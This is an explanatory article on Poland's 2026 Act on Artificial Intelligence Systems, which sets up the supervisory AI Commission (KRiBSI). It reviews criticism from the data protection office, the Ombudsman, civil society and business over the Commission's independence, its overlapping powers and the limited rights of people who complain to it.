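# Criticism of Poland's Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems by public bodies, civil society and business

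## What does the Act set up, and how was it consulted on?

Poland's Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems (*ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji*) sets up the supervision of AI in Poland. It complements the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which binds Polish companies and public offices directly but relies on each member state to provide an authority to enforce it. Poland chose to create a new one, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI, or the AI Commission). The Ministry of Digital Affairs drafted the Act, President Karol Nawrocki signed it on 24 July 2026, and most of it took effect on 11 August.

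During the bill's almost two years in drafting and in parliament, the Personal Data Protection Office (UODO), the Commissioner for Human Rights (the Ombudsman), civil society groups, business associations and lawyers criticised its successive versions. Their criticism was mainly about who should sit on the new body, how independent of the government it would be, what people who complained to it could obtain, and whether Polish firms would carry burdens that EU law does not require; little of it concerned technology.

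### What EU law decides and what it leaves to Poland

The EU AI Act defines an AI system, sorts systems by risk and sets out the duties of those who build and use them. Polish lawmakers could not change any of this. Almost every definition in the published Act, Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), refers to the EU text.

The government described the remaining national tasks in its explanatory memorandum, *Uzasadnienie*. Poland had to name a market surveillance authority to check whether AI systems comply with the EU AI Act, and a notifying authority to approve the bodies that certify those systems. The minister for digital affairs became the notifying authority. National law also had to set the procedure for cases and complaints and provide the power to impose fines. Regulatory sandboxes, where firms test AI systems under supervision,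 needed a national host as well.

The EU AI Act bans a short list of practices. Among the systems it allows, it regulates high-risk ones most strictly. These include systems used in recruitment, education, credit assessment and policing, and those that perform safety functions in regulated products. Chatbots and generators of synthetic content are subject to transparency rules, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine or its output. Most other systems face few obligations. General-purpose models, which can serve many different applications, have separate rules.

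These duties start at different times, and the EU moved the most important dates just before the Polish Act took effect. The European Commission had proposed the change on 19 November 2025 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package to simplify digital law. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case (*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review, and those for systems embedded in products start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

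| Date | What starts to apply under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on national authorities; fines for prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
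| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems embedded in products (originally 2 August 2027) |

In the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council justified the delay partly because technical standards were late and partly because countries were slow to set up national supervision. Poland was one of the slow countries. It should have had its authorities in place by 2 August 2025 and missed that date by more than a year.

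The postponement also limits what the AI Commission will do at first. The government wrote in its memorandum that the bill does not cover the supervision of high-risk systems. Authorities responsible for medicine, transport, public security, borders and migration are to join the system under later legislation, which the government delayed to wait first for European guidelines and then for the Omnibus. The Commission's early cases will therefore mostly concern banned practices and transparency, and Poland needs another law before December 2027.

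### The AI Commission

The government argued that a new body was needed because no existing office had both the legal position and the staff required. A minister could not do the job because the EU AI Act requires an authority independent of the government administration. The competition, telecommunications and data protection regulators had all recently taken on other EU duties, and if they divided the work, they would also have to compete for the same few specialists. The government cited Spain, which had already created a specialised agency. It also argued that a single body would cost less, since each regulator with a share of the work would otherwise need its own experts in AI, cybersecurity, data protection and fundamental rights. The cost argument is weaker if the regulators could share a pool of experts.

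Under Article 19 of the published Act, the AI Commission has seven members. They are a chair, two deputies and four people designated by other regulators: the president of the competition and consumer office (UOKiK), the Financial Supervision Authority, the National Broadcasting Council and the president of the Office of Electronic Communications. Earlier plans included seats for UODO and the Ombudsman, but neither has a vote.

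The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, appoints the chair for five years with the consent of the Senate, the upper house. If the Senate does not vote within a month, this counts as consent. A candidate needs Polish citizenship, a master's degree, a substantial record in AI and at least three years in management in the digital sector. Nobody may serve more than two terms. A five-person panel selects up to three candidates for deputy in an open competition, and the chair appoints the deputies from among them. The chair chooses two of the panel's members, and the Social Council (the AI Commission's advisory body), the President of UODO and the president of the Polish Academy of Sciences choose one each.

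The AI Commission decides by simple majority with at least five members present, and the chair's vote breaks a tie. Until the first deputies take office, it consists of the chair and four designated members, so a single absence blocks every resolution. The members are independent by law, but the Commission has no office of its own, and the Ministry supplies its staff and premises. Article 127 of the text the Sejm passed in June, *Ustawa z dnia 11 czerwca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), caps state spending under the Act at 9.3 million złoty in 2026 and 23.74 million in 2027, with the cap rising to 29.68 million in 2035.

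Article 2 of the published Act excludes the use of AI in national defence, the work of the special services and most scientific research. The prime minister, or the minister who coordinates the special services, checks how those services use AI. The Internal Security Agency and the Intelligence Agency must also cover their use of AI in a separate part of their activity reports.

### Inspections, complaints, opinions and fines

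The Act's rules on enforcement are easiest to follow as the stages of a case. (Article numbers here come from the June text; from Article 36 onwards, the published Act numbers the same provisions one lower.)

An inspection under Articles 49 to 58 normally takes place remotely, at least seven days after notice. If the AI Commission has good reason to suspect harm to life, health, safety or fundamental rights, it can send inspectors to the premises and skip the notice period. Inspectors may demand documents, e-mails and access to computer systems, including another company's cloud if the inspected firm keeps relevant data there. If they find irregularities, the AI Commission issues recommendations and normally allows at least 30 days to carry them out. A firm that does not comply risks formal proceedings.

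Under Article 60, individuals, companies and other organisations can also submit complaints. They must identify or describe the system, set out the facts and explain why they suspect a breach. If the AI Commission agrees that a breach may have occurred, it opens proceedings itself.

Proceedings may last up to six months. The AI Commission can first issue a warning, and the party then has 21 days to report what it has done. If the AI Commission finds a breach, it orders the party to remove the effects within 14 days. Under a faster procedure, if a system directly endangers life, health, safety or fundamental rights, the AI Commission can order the operator to stop using it or withdraw it with immediate effect. Appeals go to the competition and consumer protection court in Warsaw.

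Fines apply in the cases and amounts set by the EU AI Act, which allows up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice. A party that ends the breach and discloses everything relevant can negotiate a settlement that cuts the fine by 20 to 70 per cent, or by 30 to 90 per cent if it reports itself before any case begins. An appeal suspends payment.

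For 150 złoty, a firm can also ask the AI Commission for an opinion by describing an existing or planned use of AI and giving its own legal assessment, which the AI Commission then confirms or corrects. The AI Commission must answer within 30 days, or 60 in especially complicated cases. If it misses the deadline, the firm's assessment stands as the official opinion. The opinion binds the AI Commission and any authority it consulted in that case, and a firm that follows it is protected until the AI Commission changes or withdraws it. In Rzeczpospolita's *Ustawa o AI weszła już w życie* (2026), Gabriela Bar, a lawyer who specialises in new technologies, called this possibly one of the Act's most practical instruments, because firms more often struggle to apply a very general rule to their own product than to find a rule at all. The AI Commission must publish its opinions without identifying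 details, so they can also help other firms.

### The Social Council and the sandboxes

The Social Council gives outsiders a formal advisory role. The AI Commission elects its 9 to 15 unpaid members for two-year terms. Candidates may be nominated by the Ombudsman, the ombudsmen for children, patients and small businesses, the chief labour inspector, local government, universities, trade unions, employers, business chambers and civil society organisations. The Commission need not follow the Council's opinions, but they become public. The Council can also ask for proceedings over a suspected breach, and it can ask the Sejm to dismiss a Commission chair who has broken the rules on conflicts of interest.

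A regulatory sandbox lasts between 6 and 12 months, and firms compete for places. Participation is free for micro, small and medium-sized enterprises, and other companies pay no more than four times the minimum monthly wage. The President of the Personal Data Protection Office (UODO) advises on personal data. Afterwards, a participant can obtain a free individual opinion within 14 days.

Article 92 of the June text offers sandbox participants exemption from certain duties and support in meeting the requirements of the EU AI Act. The exemptions cover duties such as risk management files, technical documentation and conformity assessment. These all apply to high-risk systems, so there is little to exempt anyone from before December 2027, and early participants will mainly receive support. Deputy minister Dariusz Standerski promised the full range of services from the start, without a pilot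 phase, in Rzeczpospolita's *Polska komisja ds. AI rozpocznie pracę w listopadzie* (2026). In the same article, Paula Skrzypecka, a specialist in technology law, doubted that typical business products would gain much. She had never met a project that a sandbox had really sped up, though she saw some use for systems intended for the public sector.

### From the first draft to the law in force

The Ministry began with an open pre-consultation on the outline of the bill from 2 to 23 April 2024. A clear majority of respondents favoured a new supervisory authority, according to the government's memorandum. The first full draft is dated 15 October 2024 and the redraft 10 February 2025. Glacis' *Poland's EU AI Act Implementation Status*, a vendor's guide, gives publication dates one day later for both and describes the redraft as a response to the public consultation. Further versions followed in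 June and September 2025, before and after the EU deadline for naming national authorities.

A Polish government bill normally passes through three channels: other ministries negotiate the text, public bodies give opinions, and organisations and citizens comment in public consultation. The Ministry answered the comments in tables that give its position beside each one, so readers can trace an objection from one draft to the next. In its memorandum, the government counted two rounds of consultation with the public, private and non-governmental sectors. ZPF, an association of financial companies, was still pressing its views after the bill's first reading in the Sejm.

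The Council of Ministers adopted the bill on 31 March 2026, as TVP Info reported, and the Sejm received it as print 2443, *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji*. The description of fines in Article 1 changed during the parliamentary stage. In Sejm print 2614, it covered only breaches of the EU AI Act; the text the Sejm passed on 11 June added breaches of the Polish Act itself. But the operative rule, Article 105 of the June text, still ties fines to the cases set out in the EU AI Act.

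On 25 June the Senate proposed 25 amendments in its *Uchwała w sprawie ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026). Most corrected wording, cross-references or contradictions. One deleted a duplicate article on asset declarations, which shifted the numbering of later articles. Another gave the Senate one month to decide on dismissing a chair.

Amendment 25 mattered more. The June text gave the Sejm and the Senate a shared two months to appoint the first chair, and the senators feared that if the Sejm voted late, they would have no time to consider the candidate. They proposed giving each chamber a month. They also wanted the deadline for the first meeting to run from the Senate's consent, since a fixed date might pass before there was anyone to call the meeting.

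The Act is dated 3 July 2026, the day the Sejm finished considering the amendments. The first thirteen amendments appear in the text published in Dziennik Ustaw, the official journal. Amendment 25 probably failed, because on 11 August Rzeczpospolita still gave the original deadlines of two months for the chair and three for the first meeting. If so, the problem the senators identified remained in the law.

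Dziennik Ustaw published the Act on 27 July. The Ministry's duty to prepare the AI Commission's operations began the next day, and most of the Act took effect on 11 August. The rules on individual opinions, inspections, complaints, proceedings and fines did not take effect until 28 October 2026, almost 21 months after the first EU bans began to apply.

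## Does the AI Commission encroach on the data protection authority and the Ombudsman?

The first draft of the bill, from October 2024, gave UODO and the Ombudsman each a seat on the AI Commission, but both declined. A seat would have given them a vote on orders and fines, but it would also have made them share responsibility for decisions that people could later ask them to examine. UODO also objected that the bill gave the Commission tasks that EU law reserves for data protection authorities.

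### The seat that UODO refused

Mirosław Wróblewski, the President of UODO, set out his case in a November 2024 letter to Krzysztof Gawkowski, the minister for digital affairs. He wrote that the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights require an independent authority to check compliance with data protection rules. In Poland, only the President of UODO has that role. He also cited two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *Commission v Austria*, the Court held that a data protection authority must be free of any outside influence, direct or indirect, that could steer its decisions. In *Commission v Hungary*, it added that even the possibility of such influence may be enough to undermine independence.

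The EU AI Act does not change this standard. Under Article 2(7), the Act does not affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and recital 10 extends this to the tasks and powers of the authorities that enforce data protection law. Wróblewski concluded that decisions about personal data in AI systems still belong to UODO, even if another body also supervises those systems. Articles 7 and 9 of the October draft conflicted with that conclusion. They put his representative on the AI Commission and required members to support its chair, particularly in matters within their own institutions' remit. A UODO official would have worked for another authority on questions that UODO must decide independently, and no provision protected the official's freedom to disagree. Wróblewski thought the representative could attend only as an adviser or observer, free from the chair's instructions, and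 that the AI Commission should stay out of data protection questions.

The two judgments concern outside pressure on a data protection authority. A vote in another body is not pressure in the usual sense, but it can still constrain the authority. If UODO's representative had voted to clear a system and someone had then complained to UODO about it, UODO would have had to judge a matter on which its own official had already taken a side. The refusal was therefore reasonable, but as a result none of the four regulators that now designate voting members has fundamental rights as its main task.

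The Ministry removed the seat and offered observer status instead. Under Article 19 of the published Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights may attend the AI Commission's meetings but cannot vote. In April 2026 Wróblewski wrote to the Sejm's chancellery that this satisfied him, because he could attend every meeting and still keep his independence.

His status as an observer is based on Article 77 of the EU AI Act. That article requires each country to publish a list of the bodies that enforce fundamental rights, and entitles those bodies to see the documentation of high-risk systems when they need it for their work. The Ministry's first list, from October 2024, left UODO out. Wróblewski objected that other countries, such as France and Malta, were including their data protection authorities, and the Ministry added UODO on 9 May 2025.

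In Poland these bodies can access documents and, under Articles 50 and 59 of the text that the Sejm passed in June 2026, also request an inspection or formal proceedings. If the AI Commission finds during proceedings that a system puts fundamental rights at risk, it must inform the bodies on the list. UODO therefore can influence which cases the Commission takes up, although it gave up a vote on their outcome.

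The chair of the AI Commission designates the fundamental rights bodies and keeps the list (Article 25), so UODO's position depends partly on the authority it is supposed to watch. Leaving UODO out again would be hard to defend under EU law, but Wróblewski wanted certainty and asked for an explicit provision in the Polish data protection act. The Sejm added only a sentence saying that the President of UODO cooperates with the AI Commission. Wróblewski had already criticised that sentence as an empty formula that repeats a duty under EU law.

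The other weak point is that Article 21 lets the AI Commission work by correspondence instead of meeting, circulating documents among its members, and the Act gives observers no part in that procedure. UODO's right to attend every meeting is worth less if the AI Commission settles sensitive cases this way.

### AI in policing, at borders and in the courts

For most high-risk systems, a country may choose the market surveillance authority. Article 74(8) of the EU AI Act narrows that choice for high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, the justice system and democratic processes such as elections, including biometric systems used for those purposes. The October draft did not designate an authority for these systems. It only required the AI Commission to cooperate with UODO on such cases, without explaining how.

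Wróblewski called this a failure to implement EU law. He explained that the article does not take effect by itself, because national law has to designate the authority. He also argued that Polish lawmakers could not choose a body other than the one the article indicates, and in April 2026 he described the matter as the exclusive competence of the data protection authority.

The wording does not reserve this role for the data protection authority. A country must designate either that authority or another one that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for the police and criminal justice. Wróblewski set out both options in 2024, but in his 2026 letter he cut the quotation off just before the second. He also relied on a July 2024 statement by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities.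 The Board recommended that countries designate those authorities for this group of systems. This is a serious policy argument, though it comes from the authorities that would gain the powers, and a recommendation makes most sense if countries have a choice.

UODO was right on the narrower point, because Poland cannot designate just any authority, and a duty to cooperate with UODO does not amount to designating it. It is also doubtful whether the AI Commission could qualify under the second option. The directive requires, among other things, a transparent appointment procedure, a term of at least four years, and staff whom the authority itself chooses and alone directs. The AI Commission's chair is appointed for five years with parliament's approval, but its staff work for the Ministry. Article 44 of the June text helps by making them independent when they carry out tasks on the AI Commission's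 behalf, but it does not give the AI Commission its own staff.

The Act does not resolve the question. The government deleted the clause on cooperation under Article 74(8) of the EU AI Act, and Wróblewski welcomed the deletion because the clause treated UODO as a helper in a field he considered UODO's own. But no provision designates UODO or any other authority specifically for the systems covered by Article 74(8). Article 5 of the Polish Act makes the AI Commission the market surveillance authority for AI systems in general, with no exception for policing or borders. Article 20 limits the specific duty to cooperate with UODO to regulatory sandboxes and matters in the Act itself. A separate line covers the Prosecutor General and AI in the prosecution of offenders.

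One can read this as a gap or as a tacit designation of the AI Commission, which would then have to meet the directive's conditions. The promised law on high-risk systems could still settle the matter. For now, UODO has had a clause it opposed removed, but it has not gained the power it asked for.

### One complaint, two authorities and two courts

The overlap between the two authorities matters sooner in ordinary complaints. For example, a call centre might use software that rates employees' moods from their voices and keeps the recordings. The EU AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The GDPR requires the call centre to have a legal basis for processing the recordings and to inform employees clearly. An employee who objects to the software could complain to both the AI Commission and UODO.

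The AI Commission would examine whether the software infers emotions. Under Article 60 of the June text, it may cooperate with UODO while it examines the complaint, but it does not have to. UODO would examine whether the employer may process the recordings in this way, so it would also need to know what the software extracts from a voice. If both authorities found a breach, the company could challenge both decisions by arguing that the software measures only loudness and speed.

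The appeal against the AI Commission's decision goes to the competition court in Warsaw, while the challenge to UODO's decision goes to the administrative courts. The competition court might accept the company's claim that its software does not detect emotions and overturn the Commission's decision, while an administrative court rejects the claim and upholds UODO's. The two routes end in different supreme courts. The EU's Court of Justice could give both a binding interpretation of EU law, but it would not decide what the software does.

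Wróblewski warned of conflicts between the authorities and between the courts. He noted that neither the EU AI Act nor the GDPR takes precedence as the more specific law, and that UODO already deals with AI companies, for example over what they tell users whose ChatGPT conversations are used as training data. He also criticised the lack of a rule on transferring cases. Poland's code of administrative procedure partly fills that gap by requiring an authority to forward a matter that belongs to another. This covers a complaint purely about personal data that reaches the AI Commission by mistake, but not the call-centre employee's case, in which both authorities are competent.

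Employers of Poland, a business association, also complained that the bill did not define UODO's powers over AI. In *Tabela uwag do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji (UC71)*, its table of responses to the second round of comments, the Ministry of Digital Affairs (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji) replied that it wanted to keep the two authorities' powers separate. UODO would handle cases under the GDPR, and the AI Commission would handle cases under the EU AI Act. This division does not settle what happens when applying both laws depends on the same disputed fact.

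An existing regulator could have taken on the whole task. The Prime Minister's Chancellery had asked the Ministry to reconsider that option and named UODO as one of several authorities with a comparable legal position. The office that supervises medical devices cited this request in the same consultation because it feared double supervision in its own field. If UODO had been in charge of both laws, one authority would at least have established the facts in the call-centre case. But UODO would have needed far more technical staff, and Wróblewski was already complaining that the government gave his office new duties while ignoring its budget needs.

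UODO relies on *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21), a July 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice, to show how authorities should handle such overlaps. Germany's competition office had prohibited Meta from combining Facebook users' data with data from other services and websites without their consent. It had used the GDPR to help establish that Meta was abusing its market power, and Meta challenged the decision. The Court held that a competition authority may examine compliance with the GDPR where its own case requires this. But it must consult the data protection authority and may not contradict that authority's earlier decisions on the same conduct.

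Wróblewski read the judgment as confirming that only data protection authorities may interpret the GDPR. This overstates the ruling, because the Court let the German office interpret the GDPR under certain conditions. The judgment better supports his practical request of April 2026 for a statutory right to submit a reasoned position in any AI Commission case involving personal data. The AI Commission would have to take that position into account in its decision. He also asked for rules on how the two authorities would exchange information. The June text does not include the right to submit a position, and its closest equivalent to a working procedure is UODO's advisory role in regulatory sandboxes.

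The AI Commission's individual opinions for firms make the problem worse. In 2024 Wróblewski insisted that the AI Commission's interpretations could not bind him on data protection. But an opinion binds any authority consulted about it, so UODO is formally bound if it is consulted, even if the AI Commission disregards its view, and is not bound otherwise. UODO would have good grounds for ignoring an opinion that extended to data protection, because the opinions concern only the EU AI Act and the Polish Act, and a Polish statute cannot override the GDPR. Still, the rule gives UODO a reason to avoid being consulted, even though it wants to be.

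The June text removes one possible duplication by omitting the October draft's chapter on reporting AI incidents. Under that chapter, the AI Commission's chair would have passed reports on to UODO. Wróblewski could not tell from the chapter what UODO should do with them, or whether companies would still have to notify UODO of data breaches within 72 hours, as the GDPR requires.

Pamela Krzypkowska, the AI Commission's first chair, said in Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026) on 30 September that complaints about AI were already arriving, four weeks before the Act's complaint procedure took effect. The two authorities may therefore soon have to work out in practice what the Act leaves open.

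### Personal data in the AI Commission's own files

The AI Commission also processes personal data itself. Its investigations can gather information about users of digital services and devices, most of whom will have no connection to any breach. Article 26(7) of the October draft would have released the Commission from several GDPR duties towards these users whenever those duties would prevent it from carrying out its tasks. Users could have lost the right to see and correct their data, to have its use restricted during a dispute, and to learn which recipients had been told of a correction or deletion.

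Marcin Wiącek (2024), the Ombudsman, objected that the exemption covered all the AI Commission's tasks, including educational projects and information campaigns as well as inspections. The AI Commission would also have decided itself when the exemption applied, and the Ministry had not explained why the exemption had to be so broad. Wróblewski argued that a general reference to the AI Commission's tasks did not meet the standard in Article 23 of the GDPR, which lets countries restrict these rights for certain important public purposes only if the law is specific about the purpose, the data, the extent of the restriction and the safeguards against abuse.

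The Ministry removed the restrictions in stages. The February 2025 draft restored the rights to see and correct data but kept the other restrictions. In March, the Ombudsman (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich, 2025) repeated that the clause was too general and still lacked a justification. He also criticised a new provision that let the AI Commission inform people about the use of their data through a notice on its premises or website, rather than individually as the GDPR normally requires. Neither provision is in the June text, so the ordinary GDPR rules apply.

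UODO also obtained clearer rules on what data the AI Commission may hold and for how long. Article 40 of the June text expressly covers data on criminal convictions, as UODO had requested. In 2024 Wróblewski had questioned an unexplained five-year storage limit. The June text allows storage for ten years from the end of proceedings, but requires the AI Commission to check at least every five years whether it still needs the data and to delete any it no longer needs. Wróblewski thanked the government for the new limit because it runs from a defined event.

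### The Ombudsman's two refusals

The Ombudsman objected to a seat on the AI Commission on constitutional grounds. Article 210 of the Polish constitution makes him independent of other state bodies and answerable only to the Sejm. Wiącek pointed to a 2010 judgment in which the Constitutional Tribunal interpreted this as banning structural or functional ties that could make the Ombudsman dependent on another body. He is also not part of the public administration, whereas the AI Commission issues administrative decisions.

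His second, more practical argument was that people who believe the AI Commission has treated them unfairly can turn to the Ombudsman. If his representative had helped make the decision, he would have been examining his own office's work, contrary to the principle that nobody may judge their own case. The Ministry accepted this, and the next draft no longer included the seat. Wiącek did not object to nominating candidates for the Social Council, which is purely advisory.

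The issue returned on a smaller scale in June 2026. The Sejm's *Sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii* (2026) includes a minority motion by three members to give a representative of the Ombudsman one of the chair's two places on the panel that shortlists deputy chairs. On 2 June the Ministry asked the Ombudsman's office about a new wording of the provision, and Stanisław Trociuk (2026), the deputy Ombudsman, replied the next day. He wrote that the Ombudsman might have to examine complaints about the recruitment, and people could then doubt the Ombudsman's impartiality if his representative had taken part in it.

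This objection is weaker than the one from 2024, and Trociuk worded it more cautiously. A member of a recruitment panel does not issue decisions or impose fines, but the role goes further than nominating candidates for the Social Council. The Ombudsman's representative would have helped choose among the candidates, and a rejected candidate could then have complained to the Ombudsman about the choice. The Sejm left the panel as it was, without a representative of the Ombudsman.

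## Is the AI Commission independent, and what can a person who complains to it obtain?

UODO and the Ombudsman stayed off the AI Commission to protect their own independence. Between the first draft and the final text, the government lost influence over who leads the Commission, but the Ministry took over the staff who do its work. People who complain to the Commission can prompt a case but can't take part in it, and the final text dropped the notices that an earlier draft had promised them.

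### Appointing and dismissing the leadership

The October 2024 draft gave the prime minister a large role in choosing the AI Commission's leaders. A panel set up by the head of the Prime Minister's Chancellery would have recruited the chair, and the prime minister would have appointed the deputy chairs from candidates the chair proposed.

Instrat and Centrum Cyfrowe (2024), two foundations that work on public and digital policy, welcomed the new authority but feared that interest groups or people close to the chair might become deputies. They suggested that the Social Council should recommend the deputies or at least comment on them. They also doubted that the AI Commission would have enough technical knowledge, because the draft allowed a chair who knew law but not AI. They wanted at least three experts in designing and deploying AI tools and suggested, among other solutions, recruiting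 two voting deputies in an open competition.

The Act comes close to that proposal. The two voting deputies go through an open competition and must meet the same requirements as the chair, and the Social Council sits on the panel that shortlists them. The prime minister no longer has a role in the appointments.

The Commission's chair is also hard to remove. Article 30 of the text that the Sejm passed in June 2026 allows removal only for a conviction for an intentional crime, a ban on holding such posts, a breach of the rules on outside work and conflicts of interest, resignation, loss of Polish citizenship, or an illness that lasts more than three months. A chair cannot be removed for poor work or for a decision the government dislikes.

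If the chair dies or parliament dismisses her, the minister for digital affairs chooses which deputy takes over until parliament appoints a successor, and Article 29 sets no time limit. The deputies have less security than the chair. Articles 31 to 34 give them five-year terms but no list of grounds for dismissal, and treat their posts as employment by appointment. Under the Labour Code, whoever appointed such an employee can normally dismiss them at any time. A chair could therefore argue that she is entitled to remove a deputy who votes against her.

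### Staff, money and ministers at the table

The October 2024 and February 2025 drafts gave the AI Commission an office of its own, and the October draft let that office's employees carry out inspections. In the June 2026 text, a unit of the Ministry replaces that office, and Ministry employees carry out the inspections with an authorisation signed by the chair. The Ministry's director general remains responsible for their employment and only has to cooperate with the chair.

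The AI Commission's money also comes through the Ministry. The minister controls the part of the state budget that pays the chair and the deputies, and the fees for individual opinions go to the Ministry. Under Article 27 of the June text, the chair determines what resources the AI Commission needs and reviews this every year. If the AI Commission lacks those resources, the minister must take steps to provide them, but the article sets no deadline or minimum. The AI Commission's website, Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji, gives its address as ulica Królewska 27 in Warsaw, the Ministry's building.

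Under Article 19, representatives of the ministers who head government departments may also attend the AI Commission's meetings, but they cannot vote. Members vote openly, so an official could watch how each of them votes in a case against the official's own ministry. Neither Article 19 nor the rules on exclusion in Article 24 prevents this.

None of this clearly breaks EU law. Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias, but unlike the GDPR it does not require them to choose and direct their own staff. The arrangement would be most awkward in a case against the Ministry, which has AI projects of its own, because Ministry employees would be investigating their employer. By law they are independent in this work, and only the AI Commission's members can issue decisions, but the members would depend on the evidence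 these employees collected.

### The choice of the first chair

The Act requires an open competition for the deputies but not for the chair. On 4 September 2026 the Sejm settled who could nominate candidates: its Speaker or a group of 35 members, as Łozińska (2026) reported in *Kto pokieruje komisją ds. sztucznej inteligencji?*

In *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (10 September 2026), the transparency group Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska and 21 other organisations called on the speakers of both chambers to publish the list of candidates for chair and hold a public hearing where civil society could ask questions. They argued that the first chair would strongly influence how Poland applied the new rules, and that an open process would make an independent and competent choice more likely.

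The hearing took place. On 11 September, Łozińska (2026) reported in *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* that it was scheduled for 15 September and that the only candidate so far was Pamela Krzypkowska, deputy director of the Ministry's GovTech department. Nominations closed on 14 September, the day before the hearing, so the public would have had almost no time to look into a late candidate. The process was open, but it does not appear to have been competitive.

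Krzypkowska studied at Warsaw University of Technology's mathematics and information science faculty and has a degree in philosophy. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026), she worked at Microsoft before she joined the Ministry, where she headed the research and innovation department. There she oversaw the Polish language model PLLuM and the building of two AI computing centres, and she helped write the government's AI policy. The bill's impact assessment listed her as a contact. She had the technical background that Instrat and Centrum Cyfrowe wanted in a chair, but she came from the office that the AI Commission most needs to be independent of.

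At the Senate hearing, civil society representatives asked her about the regulator's independence, support for businesses and the safety of users, including during elections. She spoke for almost an hour and a half, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026). She presented the AI Commission mainly as a regulator that enforces the rules while giving firms legal certainty and helping them use AI safely, rather than one that punishes them.

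The Sejm appointed the head of the new office on 18 September by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions, and the Senate consented on 24 September. She stressed that she would be independent of the Ministry, according to Bankier.pl's *Polska ma "szeryfa" od AI. Senat zatwierdził szefową nowego urzędu* (2026).

The Act does little to back up that promise. Its rule on exclusion, in Article 24 of the June text, covers meetings about cases in which the chair is a party, and she would not be a party to a case about a system she had worked on at the Ministry. The code of administrative procedure, which fills gaps in the Act, allows for exclusion when someone's impartiality is reasonably in doubt. How she acts in the first such case will be better evidence of her independence than her answer in September.

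### Who sits on the Social Council

The October 2024 draft let foundations and associations nominate members of the Social Council only if their statutes included work on the development of AI. Instrat and Centrum Cyfrowe pointed out that this could exclude them and the digital rights group Panoptykon. Many such organisations work on human rights online, data ethics or digital education without mentioning AI in their statutes.

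This objection succeeded. Under Article 46 of the June 2026 text, groups can also nominate candidates if their statutes cover new technologies, technological justice, human rights, digital education or culture, or information security. So can groups that manage copyright collectively. The two foundations had also asked for ethics to be added to the fields in which members should have experience. The June text does not include it, but the list is not exhaustive, so an ethicist who knows AI could still qualify.

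Despite the wider choice of candidates, the Social Council is still not independent of the AI Commission, which it advises. The Commission elects the Council's members, appoints its chair from two candidates the Council puts forward, and adopts its rules of procedure. The Commission can also remove a member for breaching confidentiality or having a conflict of interest.

These ties matter most when the AI Commission's chair has a conflict of interest, because the people who would have to ask the Sejm to dismiss her are chosen by a body she leads. By early November 2026 the AI Commission had held its first meeting and opened the call for candidates.

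### A right to complain, but not to an answer

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision and have a procedure for handling them, but the article does not specify what the complainant should receive. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority must tell complainants about the progress and outcome of their case, and they can go to court if it fails to do so.

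Under the February 2025 draft of the Polish bill, complainants would be told when their complaint had arrived, when proceedings had begun and when they had ended. In March 2025 the Ombudsman argued that this was not enough, because the complainant would not be a party to the proceedings. He relied on the right to an effective remedy in EU law and the right to a court in the Polish constitution.

He also distinguished a complaint from a tip-off. The EU AI Act covers whistleblowers separately, in Article 87, whereas a person who complains under Article 85 may be pursuing their own case and may later want compensation. He asked the Ministry to decide how a finding of a breach should affect that person, including in a civil claim, and to grant them corresponding rights, such as access to the file and an appeal.

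In his view, the bill even treated complainants less favourably than the ordinary procedure for complaints about public authorities. Under the code of administrative procedure, anyone can make such a complaint, and the authority must deal with it within a month and tell the person what it has done.

The bill did not follow his advice, and it weakened the complainant's position. Under Article 61 of the June 2026 text, only those against whom the AI Commission has opened proceedings are parties. Article 60, which governs complaints, no longer provides for any of the three notices. It also sets no deadline for examining a complaint, and the six-month limit on proceedings starts only once they open.

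| | Party under investigation | Person who complained |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that proceedings have begun | The AI Commission must serve it | No duty to notify |
| Access to the case file | Yes | No |
| Evidence | Can submit and comment on it during the case | Can include it in the complaint |
| Settlement | Can request and accept one | No role |
| Appeal to the Warsaw court | Yes | No |

For example, a woman might find that an app has generated an intimate image of her without her consent, which the EU AI Act now bans. She can submit a complaint describing the app and what happened. The AI Commission could fine the operator and order it to withdraw the app, but she would receive none of the fine. If the AI Commission took no action, she might never find out, and she would have no decision to appeal. If it found a breach, she could read the published decision, with any trade secrets removed,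 and use it in an ordinary civil claim.

A complainant could also benefit indirectly from two measures, though she has no say in whether either is used. Under Article 62 of the June text, the AI Commission can tell an operator to inform the people its system affects. In a settlement, the operator can undertake to repair some or all of the damage.

A civil society organisation might be able to do more, because the code of administrative procedure lets such organisations join someone else's case with the rights of a party if their statutory aims and the public interest justify it. But the Act defines parties so narrowly that the courts may have to decide whether this is possible.

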